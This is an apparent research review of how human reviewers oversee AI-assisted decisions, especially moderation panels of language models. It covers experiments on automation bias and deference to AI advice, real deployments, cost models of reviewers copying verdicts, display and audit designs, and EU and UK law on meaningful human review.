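Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl have run several experiments on moral advice in which they randomly varied the recommendation. In *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022), US participants imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger. For example, they might be a recruiter who thought the stranger was the better applicant but felt an obligation to the friend. An advisor then told them that favoring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers analyzed answers from 1,593 people across three experiments.

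The experiments varied what participants knew about the advisor. In one, the algorithm imitated impartial human advisors. In another, participants did not know what its advice was based on. In the last, it imitated convicted criminals. For comparison, some participants received advice from an impartial person or a convicted criminal instead.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a later experiment on the bridge version of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each of the 1,269 participants analyzed read a recommendation for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. Some knew that the recommendation came from ChatGPT, and the others were told that it came from a "moral advisor".

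| Choice | Source of advice | Chose it when advised for | Chose it when advised against | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor the friend | Impartial person | 43% | 23% | 20 |
| Favor the friend | Algorithm imitating impartial people | 34% | 20% | 14 |
| Favor the friend | Algorithm, basis unknown | 32% | 21% | 11 |
| Favor the friend | Algorithm imitating criminals | 36% | 15% | 21 |
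| Favor the friend | Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | −1 |
| Push the stranger | Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Push the stranger | Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| Push the stranger | ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Push the stranger | ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Participants ignored the convicted criminal but followed an algorithm that imitated criminals. The effect of the algorithm with an unknown basis narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), but it was significant on a finer measure of how strongly people leaned toward the friend or the stranger.

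The advice had a much larger effect in the bridge case than in the recruiting case. This may be partly because few people have ever faced the bridge choice, whereas most have some idea of what a fair recruiter should do. A moderator applying a policy she knows is probably closer to the recruiter. If so, the smaller effects are the better guide to how moderators would respond, though even those mean that at least one person in seven would have given whichever answer the impartial algorithm recommended.

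The versions without an argument help distinguish persuasion from copying. A reviewer who changes her mind after reading a good argument has exercised judgment. But advice without an argument gave participants nothing to weigh, and it influenced them at least as much as advice with one. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and a reviewer with a long queue has even more reason to take it.

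People also seem to be poor judges of how much advice influences them. In the experiments on friends and strangers, only about a quarter said they would have judged differently without it, while more than half thought other participants would have. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested this again in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, using the bridge dilemma and a version in which a person can switch the trolley to another track. Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, but the judgments they claimed they would have made still differed according to the advice they had received. So asking reviewers whether they decided independently is unlikely to reveal much.

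That experiment analyzed only 767 of its 1,851 participants, since the rest could not correctly identify the advisor and its advice. The effect may be weaker among people who pay less attention. The researchers also chose ChatGPT answers from December 2022 that took a clear side. They report that later versions no longer did so on this dilemma, but a moderation panel that must answer "keep" or "remove" will still take sides.

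*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced people much as an expert's did, but it did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced. Trust in AI made no difference, so choosing reviewers who are skeptical of AI may not prevent them from copying its verdict.

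### Whether reasons increase conformity

A newer experiment found that a machine's reasons do matter. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people rate actions in 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered alone. Another group answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answer, most of them before the participant spoke. The rest heard a synthesized voice that they believed belonged to an autonomous AI. It gave some of them only an answer and others an answer with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The scripted answers went against common moral norms in 12 of the dilemmas.

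Participants who heard the AI's reasons conformed 0.80 standard deviations more than those who heard only its answers. They conformed about as much as those who faced the human majority (the difference of 0.22 was not significant), but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between these two groups.

The paper also describes its conformity measure inconsistently. Venerina and colleagues calculate how far each person's ratings were from a set of "predicted" answers and treat a small distance as conformity. But they write that these predicted answers came from the control group, whose members answered alone, so a small distance would be a sign of independence. The conclusion holds only if the predicted answers were in fact the scripted ones. The reported comparisons of conformity also leave out the control group, so they don't show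 how far the AI moved people from what they would have said alone.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people gave in to other people in public but sincerely changed their minds after hearing the AI. A simpler explanation is that people feel no need to pretend to agree with a machine. In the group that heard the AI's answers without reasons, only 0.8% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, although this group conformed much less.

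The bridge experiment is stronger evidence because it had far more participants and a simple outcome. The two results may also be compatible, because reasons may matter most when people would otherwise distrust the machine. In the bridge experiment, advice without reasons already swayed people so much that adding an argument could have little further effect, whereas several of the Russian participants who heard answers without reasons dismissed the AI as insufficiently trained.

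A platform can't count on explanations to make reviewers more critical. The research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it when checking is not. A reviewer can check a claim about who wrote a reclaimed slur in a minute, but checking an argument that free expression outweighs an insult to believers takes about as much work as deciding the case.

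### Overseers of a discriminatory system

Reviewers can also ignore a machine too readily. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. They were paid according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed a task, or how much money the applicant returned.

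A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The instructions warned that relying on the generic AI might lead to discrimination.

Even when an AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more money by always following either AI, but participants with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

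The generic AI still changed who was chosen. Participants without an AI somewhat favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. A weak influence on each choice was enough to reverse the overall pattern because it always pushed in the same direction. In moderation, a panel that leans slightly toward removing posts in one dialect could have the same effect even if reviewers often override it.

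The Commission stressed different parts of this result in its summaries. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports as its main finding that overseers were just as likely to follow a fair AI as an unfair one. Both summaries are accurate, but someone who reads only the later one might think that overseers usually followed the AI's advice.

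People followed the AI more closely in an American experiment. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations, and their choices reflected the AI's racial bias even when that bias was moderate.

A reviewer may let a bad verdict stand out of deference, but also because it benefits the reviewer or their employer. In *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), by the same three researchers who studied moral advice, people took advantage of a machine's bad decisions instead of correcting them. Some of the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A moderator whose employer rewards speed has a similar incentive to accept whatever verdict the machine gives.

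### Evidence from real decisions

Polish job centers used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which affected the help they could get. A clerk was supposed to make the final decision, but critics often say that clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centers called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. If these figures are right, many clerks accepted results they had little faith in.

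But overrides may not capture everything the clerks did. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. If they did this by changing the answers they typed in, the program would have produced the profile they wanted, and the records would show no override.

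Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. According to press reports, officials depart from its ratings in about 3% of cases. As with the Polish figure, there is no independent assessment of the same cases for comparison, so we can't tell from this figure whether officials deferred to the tool or agreed with it.

When reviews are too short for anyone to have read the case, review time is better evidence than the override rate of whether reviewers add judgment. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was a way to handle routine claims quickly. If the reported average is accurate, the doctors cannot have looked at individual medical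 records. They may not have needed to if the claims were as routine as Cigna says.

The clearest example of reviewers correcting a machine comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show the wrong score for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could see other information about the family, so they had a way to notice that a score did not fit.

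Reviewers who often override a machine may not be improving its decisions. *Man and machine* cites several studies in which people in the justice system often overrode AI recommendations, while analyses of the first randomized trial found that providing recommendations had no effect. The review also describes some judges who outperformed an algorithm and others who did worse. When researchers gave a predictive model additional information, it got better at predicting the stronger judges' decisions and worse at predicting the weaker judges' decisions. This suggests that the stronger judges were responding to relevant facts and the weaker ones to something else.

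A machine's past performance may also affect how carefully people check it. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's working paper on recruiters, argues that a better AI gives people more reason to stop paying attention, so a person and an AI may sometimes do better together when the AI is less accurate. Routing might reduce this problem, because reviewers mostly see posts on which the panel is unreliable. But they need to find out when the panel was wrong, and nobody can tell them that about a contested post.

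Most of these settings differ from a moderation queue in another way:

| Setting | Cases people decided | Selected for difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centers | Unemployed people who registered | No |
| Catalan prisons | Routine risk assessments | No |
| Cigna | Claims that a computer had marked for rejection | No |
| Child-welfare hotline | Incoming reports, some with faulty scores | No |
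| Radiologists | 40 mammograms, 12 with planted errors | No, but errors were unusually common |
| Hiring and lending experiment | Pairs of applicants | No |
| Moral advice experiments | Dilemmas | Yes |

When a tool handles every case, most cases are probably easy, so even careful reviewers would usually agree with it. Escalated posts are harder. If the panel's majority is wrong on 40% of them and a reviewer who ignores its verdict is wrong on 20%, she would override it on about 44%. An override rate of 3% in this queue would therefore be strong evidence that reviewers were copying the majority, though the same rate would prove little about the Catalan officials.

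### What copying costs

At the same two error rates, copying quickly uses up the benefit of review. If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 10 and a review as a loss of 1, the average loss per post without review is 0.4 × 10, or 4. An independent reviewer reduces the loss from errors to 2, and her time adds 1, so review lowers the total loss by 1 per post.

Now suppose the reviewer copies the machine on some posts, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and judges the others independently.

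| Posts on which she copies | Her error rate | Override rate | Gain per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 44% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 22% | 0 |
| 80% | 36% | 9% | −0.6 |
| 100% | 40% | 0% | −1.0 |

A reviewer who copies on half the posts still catches some errors, but their value only just pays for her time. At 80%, the platform loses 0.6 per post and would do better to let the machine decide. In general, if m is the machine's error rate, h the independent reviewer's, k the share of posts on which she copies, w the cost of an error and c the cost of a review, then

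gain = (1 − k)(m − h)w − c

The break-even point depends on how much better the reviewer is than the machine. If she would be wrong 10% of the time on her own, review has a net benefit until she copies the machine's verdict on two thirds of posts. If she would be wrong 30% of the time, review never has a net benefit.

When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' correct ratings fell by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and 37 among very experienced ones. If moderators behaved the same way, the inexperienced ones would be above the 50% break-even point and the very experienced ones below it.

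Copying also reduces the number of posts worth escalating. If a reviewer judges independently and is right 80% of the time, a post is worth escalating when the machine is less than 70% likely to be right. If she copies the machine half the time, the threshold falls to 60%, because she has to catch more errors on the posts she judges herself to justify the cost of all the reviews. If she copies on more than two thirds of posts, the threshold falls below 50%. With two possible verdicts, the one the machine picks is at least 50% likely to be right, so no post is worth sending to her.

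Which verdicts a reviewer copies matters as much as how many. Suppose another reviewer also copies the machine's verdict on 80% of posts overall, but on 95% of those where the machine is right and 57.5% of those where it is wrong. Her error rate is 27% instead of 36%, and her reviews gain 0.3 per post instead of losing 0.6. The hotline staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, so they are more like her than like someone who copies at random.

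Neither verdict on the post about believers is an error, so none of this applies to it directly. But copying still makes review less valuable there. Suppose that, with the cost of one review as the unit, the platform counts a loss of 3 whenever no person really makes the choice on a contested post. A reviewer who always decides for herself then gains the platform 2 per post. One who copies on 80% of posts prevents an average loss of only 0.6, so the platform loses 0.4 per post by paying for the review. Agreeing with the panel after weighing both sides does not count as copying here, even though it looks the same in the records.

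### Objections to relying on human oversight

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that the policies share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms appear legitimate and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto frontline staff. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

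Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly criticizes current US proposals, warning that policymakers may assume a person is exercising judgment just because one is present. He reports that in his own research, tools offering direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and this reliance later made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. He concludes that agencies should design work so that scrutiny is realistic, and test whether staff can still detect failures after long use. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise want to move from relying on individual overseers to a wider system that also monitors outcomes and specifies when to override.

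The hotline study is the best evidence against the claim that people can't do the job. Its staff corrected some of a faulty system's errors under ordinary working conditions. They were less likely to follow wrong scores, but the study doesn't show that they caught most of them, and other information could expose those errors. When a panel leans one way on a question of value, reviewers may have no such information to reveal it.

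Another reply is that a weak reviewer may still be better than none. The copying calculation supports this only up to a point, since a reviewer who copies the models often enough is worse than none. Green's argument about legitimacy raises a further objection. If the platform tells users that a person decided their case, they may not ask for other safeguards, and a moderator with a few minutes per post takes the blame for the models' verdict.

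Many oversight policies have a person oversee every decision, but a panel of AI models can send reviewers only a small share. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not just on how competent the reviewers are. Reviewers who see fewer, harder cases may defer to the models less, or they may defer more, since the moral dilemmas on which people readily followed advice were also hard cases.

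Green's demand for evidence applies to routing as much as to other forms of oversight. *Beyond accuracy* tested a routing procedure but did not observe what reviewers decided. Wawer and Chudziak's tests end once the system has chosen which posts to escalate. Yadav assigns a price to review but does not observe any reviews, and Bachar and colleagues assume that reviewers correct every error they receive.

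## Review procedures and checks on the system

The value of a review depends partly on what the platform shows the reviewer and when, and on who else decides. The platform also needs a way to find problems in posts that no reviewer sees.

### What the reviewer sees

When the models disagree about a post, the platform can show the reviewer the post alone, tell her that the models disagreed, show her how they voted, or give her the reasons for each side.

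Some evidence on the first two options comes from a study of wildlife photographs. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 pictures, and its guesses were right for half of them. Each person judged 20 pictures under each of four displays. The last two figures follow from averages the researchers report.

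| What people saw with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The notice helped. Bondi and colleagues suspect that it led people to expect a hard picture and concentrate, but they did not measure how long people took. Showing the guess did harm. When it was wrong, people who saw only the guess were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other displays. The benefit of the notice may fade in a moderation queue, because a reviewer who handles only escalated posts would see it on every one, whereas in the experiment it appeared on half the pictures.

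A deferral notice can also mislead. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a model made a prediction about each. One group saw the model's wrong predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place. The table covers only the wrong predictions.

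| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a real condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The message prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have assumed that a patient didn't have a condition if the model didn't mention it, even though each had ticked a box confirming that an unmentioned condition could still be present. The increase in missed conditions was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and 2 among those who had, though this comparison was exploratory.

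When a moderation panel checks several rules at once, a reviewer could mistake disagreement on one rule for a pass. Suppose the models agree that a post is not spam and contains no threat, but split on whether it degrades believers. If the screen shows two green ticks and a blank, the reviewer may read the blank as a third tick. Replacing the blank with "The models disagreed on this rule" would make the result harder to misread.

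Opposing answers make people trust an AI less, whether or not it is right. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) gave 428 people an AI's advice on whether film reviews were positive or negative. Those who also saw another person's opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. They took longer when the opinions often conflicted with the AI, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The effects were similar in a second experiment, where the other opinion supposedly came from another AI. In a third, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

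In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants predicted people's incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Three AIs improved accuracy compared with one, but five brought no further gain. When most of the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to follow the majority. Wide disagreement confused people, which is a problem for routing because reviewers are sent the cases on which the models are widely split. However, the researchers did not assign the level of agreement at random, so the split cases may have been harder.

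Reasons may be more useful than votes for a value choice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people facing dilemmas chose which of three AI advisors to consult. They chose the advisor that shared their values but argued for the option they did not favor in 40% of cases, the one that shared both their values and their decision in 31%, and the one that shared only their decision in 29%. Reviewers may be willing to hear the case against their first inclination if it starts from a concern they share. These choices don't show that the advice improved anyone's judgment.

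For the reclaimed slur, this evidence favors telling the reviewer that the models disagreed and couldn't see who wrote the post, but not what the majority decided. For the post about believers, she may need to see the arguments, because her job is to weigh them. The platform could show her one argument for each side, of similar length, and leave out the vote so that a three-to-two majority doesn't look like a recommendation. None of these experiments tested such a display on contested posts.

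### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

A platform can also have the reviewer record a verdict before seeing anything from the panel. She then sees the models' arguments and may change her mind. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think about a case before they can rely on a machine. It is meant to help her use the models' answers to check her own view instead of starting from them.

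A randomized trial in *npj Digital Medicine* did not find this benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

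Participants were told that the AI was 96% accurate. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and 0% of the next three sets of ten. Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Over the whole trial, accuracy did not differ significantly between those who judged before seeing the AI's answer and those who saw its answer first. In the last set, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group.

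The trial's evidence that judging first does harm is weaker than its evidence that judging first doesn't help. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with an image of a different recording, so the AI's errors were not the only change. The sets always came in the same order, and each group had only 24 people.

Among participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer, first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed. In the last three sets, their first answers were better than their final ones. Many participants had reached an independent verdict and then abandoned it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI.

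This is a reason to protect the first verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides if they differ. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If h and a are both 0.7, the total is 78.4%, and 42% of cases need a second reviewer. A single reviewer who sees the AI's advice can match 78.4% only if she is 40 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it is right than when it is wrong.

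When the AI is more accurate than people, the human tie-breaker limits the system's accuracy, and a person who sees the AI's advice and can tell good advice from bad may do better. Escalated posts are usually those on which the panel is least reliable, which favors the tie-breaker. But people and machines tend to find the same cases hard. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, when people could not see the model's guess, they were right on 66% of the pictures the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong, so the real gain would be smaller than the formula predicts.

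A reviewer's first verdict on a contested post records what she thought before she saw the models' vote, though it can't be used to check accuracy. If reviewers later see the vote and switch toward the majority much more often than toward the minority, the vote may be swaying them.

### One reviewer or several

Some systems send disputed posts to a group of people. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) does this for volunteer moderators on Reddit. Earlier studies had found that moderators of the same Reddit community disagreed on up to 23% of comments. Venire uses a small language model trained on a community's moderation log. For each comment, the model predicts how each moderator on the team would rule, using a code that identifies the moderator.

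Venire recommends a group review when it predicts that fewer than 70% of the team would agree, or when a moderator enters a ruling that it predicts at least 80% of the team would reject. The moderator can ignore the recommendation. If she accepts it, the comment stays in the queue until a set number of colleagues have voted, and the majority decides. Nobody can see how the others voted until they have voted themselves.

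Koshy and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation, using comments that several people had already labeled. One person's label served as the first ruling. In a group review, a second person voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers measured how often the outcome matched the majority of all the comment's labelers. On a large collection of comments rated for toxicity, reviewing about 30% of them in groups did nearly as well as reviewing them all in groups. On a smaller collection, where people applied an actual Reddit rule against rudeness, about 60% had to be reviewed in groups to do nearly as well.

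These results came from choosing comments where the first ruling differed from the model's predicted majority. Choosing the comments where the model expected the most disagreement did not seem to improve consistency, because another vote on a closely divided comment is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. The table shows this for reviewers drawn at random, with a third reviewer voting only if the first two disagree.

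| Share who hold the more common view | Two single reviewers agree | Two groups of three agree | Average reviews per group decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 60% | 52% | 54% | 2.48 |
| 75% | 63% | 74% | 2.38 |
| 90% | 82% | 95% | 2.18 |

A group of reviewers adds the least consistency on the posts that divide people most, and those posts also need the most reviews. A platform that wants consistent outcomes should use groups to catch rulings that most colleagues would reject. For the post about believers, a group needs a different justification, such as bringing people of different faiths and politics into the decision or making them argue it out. A vote among three people who never exchange reasons can provide only that range of views, and only if the platform chooses them for it.

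The extra reviewer time depends on how many posts go to group review. If each review takes five minutes, having one reviewer check each of 1,000 posts takes about 83 hours. Group review with one or two additional reviewers per post adds 25 to 50 hours if it covers 300 of the posts, and 83 to 167 hours if it covers all of them.

Delay may matter more than the hours reviewers spend. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that if an answer takes three days, the post is already gone. Another suggested letting the first ruling take effect and letting the group reverse it if needed, much like an appeal. Five of the eight moderators interviewed before the system was built preferred the binding vote to a version in which colleagues only suggest an action.

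### Finding missed cases

To find contested posts on which the models agree, people have to review a random sample of the posts the system decided automatically.

If reviewers examine a random sample of 300 automatically decided posts and find no problems, the platform can be 95% confident that problems affect no more than about 1% of its automatic decisions. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no problems only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A common shortcut for the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size.

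Even if only 1% of automatic decisions involve contested posts, that can be a lot of posts. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the system decided 8,175 automatically, and 100 of these (1.2%) were contested. A sample of 300 automatic decisions would include three or four contested posts on average. If it included four, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 0.4% to 3.4%. The platform would then know it was missing contested posts, but a sample of this size could easily fail to detect a doubling of the rate the following month.

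The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every problem they see. If they recognize only half, a clean sample of 300 means the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. A single reviewer can't reliably identify contested posts, because one verdict doesn't show whether others would disagree. The platform could have three people judge each sampled post separately. They would split on 75% of the posts that divide people evenly, and on 56% of those that divide people three to one. At five minutes a review, the sample would take 75 hours instead of 25. Someone would also have to read the reviewers' reasons to tell a conflict of values from a careless mistake.

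Reviewers should not know that the models agreed on the posts in the sample. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI whose advice combined an assessment of a listing's images with an assessment of its other attributes. When the two assessments agreed and the advice was wrong, people who could not see them separately overrode the advice 37.5% of the time. The reported averages imply a rate of about 25% for people who could, assuming groups of equal size. Seeing the assessments conflict did not lead people to correct the advice more often. The evidence is limited, since each comparison rests on eight listings with wrong advice, but hiding the agreement is easy because a platform can mix the sampled posts into the ordinary queue without marking them.

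Random checks have support outside moderation too. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Price for medical AI that works with little supervision from clinicians. Experts would check random samples of its output after the product reaches the market. A moderation platform would also need separate samples for groups it has reason to worry about. A sample of 300 from all posts may contain only a handful in a particular dialect, so finding no errors in the sample supports no conclusion about posts in that dialect.

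### Testing the reviewers

The same platform also has to check whether its reviewers catch problems in the cases it sends them. In the heart-sound trial, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to monitor such systems across many decisions, because individual physicians see too few cases and work under time pressure.

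Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. On a moderation platform, these would be old posts with settled answers. If reviewers normally see a verdict with each post, the planted posts would come with a wrong one. A team that catches 40 of 50 has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%. Decisions on planted posts must not affect real users, and reviewers who can recognize these posts will judge them more carefully than the rest.

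Planted errors can test reviewers only on cases that have a right answer. For value choices, the platform can plant pairs of cases that differ in one detail. A reviewer might see a post about believers of one faith and, weeks later, the same post about another faith. Different verdicts would not prove that she is biased, since the two faiths may differ in ways that matter to the policy, but she should be able to name the difference.

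Such checks depend on good records, which would include the reviewer's first and final verdicts, what was on her screen, how long she took, which outside information she opened, and her reason. A second reviewer can then decide a random share of the same posts without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. If the two disagree about a reclaimed slur, the log may show that only one of them opened the author's profile. Reviewers can be expected to disagree sometimes on the post about believers, and if a platform punished them for it, they would learn to guess what their colleagues will say.

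### When rulings become rules

A platform can reuse a ruling by writing it into the rules, adding it to the models' prompts as an example, or training the models on it. Reuse saves work, makes later decisions more consistent, and helps users learn what to expect. Three of the moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought that discovering disagreements could lead to better rules.

However, reuse can also turn one person's view into the platform's. Suppose 60% of informed people would keep the post about believers and 40% would remove it. The first reviewer then has a 40% chance of removing it. If she does, and her ruling goes into the prompts, all five copies may vote to remove the next such post. The system then stops escalating these posts, so no later reviewer can disagree, and a rule that most informed people would reject could decide thousands of posts. Asking three reviewers instead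 of one lowers the chance of a removal ruling only from 40% to 35%.

As the models learn the reviewers' early rulings, they disagree less, the queue gets shorter and decisions become more consistent. The platform's own statistics would make this look like progress, although users' opinions haven't changed. Disagreement between the models then measures how well they have learned those rulings.

Reviewers can also come to defer to the model. In Koshy and colleagues' last study, six moderators used Venire while pretending to be new to a community. Venire's model was trained on 3,369 of that community's past decisions. Most of the moderators found its predictions helpful for learning unwritten norms, and four treated agreement with the model as a reason not to involve colleagues. One said that if they felt unsure and the model seemed certain, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts".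 New moderators who work this way will tend to rule as their predecessors did, and their rulings may then be used to train the model. The study did not follow a community over time, so it doesn't show how strong this effect would be.

A platform can keep rulings open to revision in several ways. A ruling on a value choice could apply to only one post until the person accountable for the policy adopts it as a rule and gives a public reason. The platform could store every reviewer's verdict and reason, so that training on the data doesn't erase minority views. It could also send a random share of the posts covered by the rule to new reviewers who don't know how the platform has ruled before. If 40% of them would decide the other way, the post is still contested, even if the models all agree.

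### What the law counts as human review

European and British law both distinguish real human involvement from a formality. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

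The article doesn't define how much a human must do. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only the panel's verdict, or whose employer doesn't let her depart from it, would fail this test. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, a person's later decision may not be enough if it draws strongly on a machine's score.

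Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Under Article 26, organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, recommends set procedures for overrides as one way to counter automation bias.

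An amendment that entered into force in July postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly how to comply. Article 14 does list what an overseer must be able to do, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors.

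The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to ordinary content moderation than the AI Act, which does not list such moderation as a high-risk use. When a user contests a removal through a platform's internal complaint system, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint and bars the platform from deciding it by automated means alone.

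The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The government can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful.

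British law now permits most significant automated decisions if the organization tells people about them, lets them state their case and contest the result, and has a person intervene on request. The rules are stricter when a decision relies on sensitive data, including data about religious beliefs. This might matter for posts like the one about believers, if they reveal the user's own beliefs.

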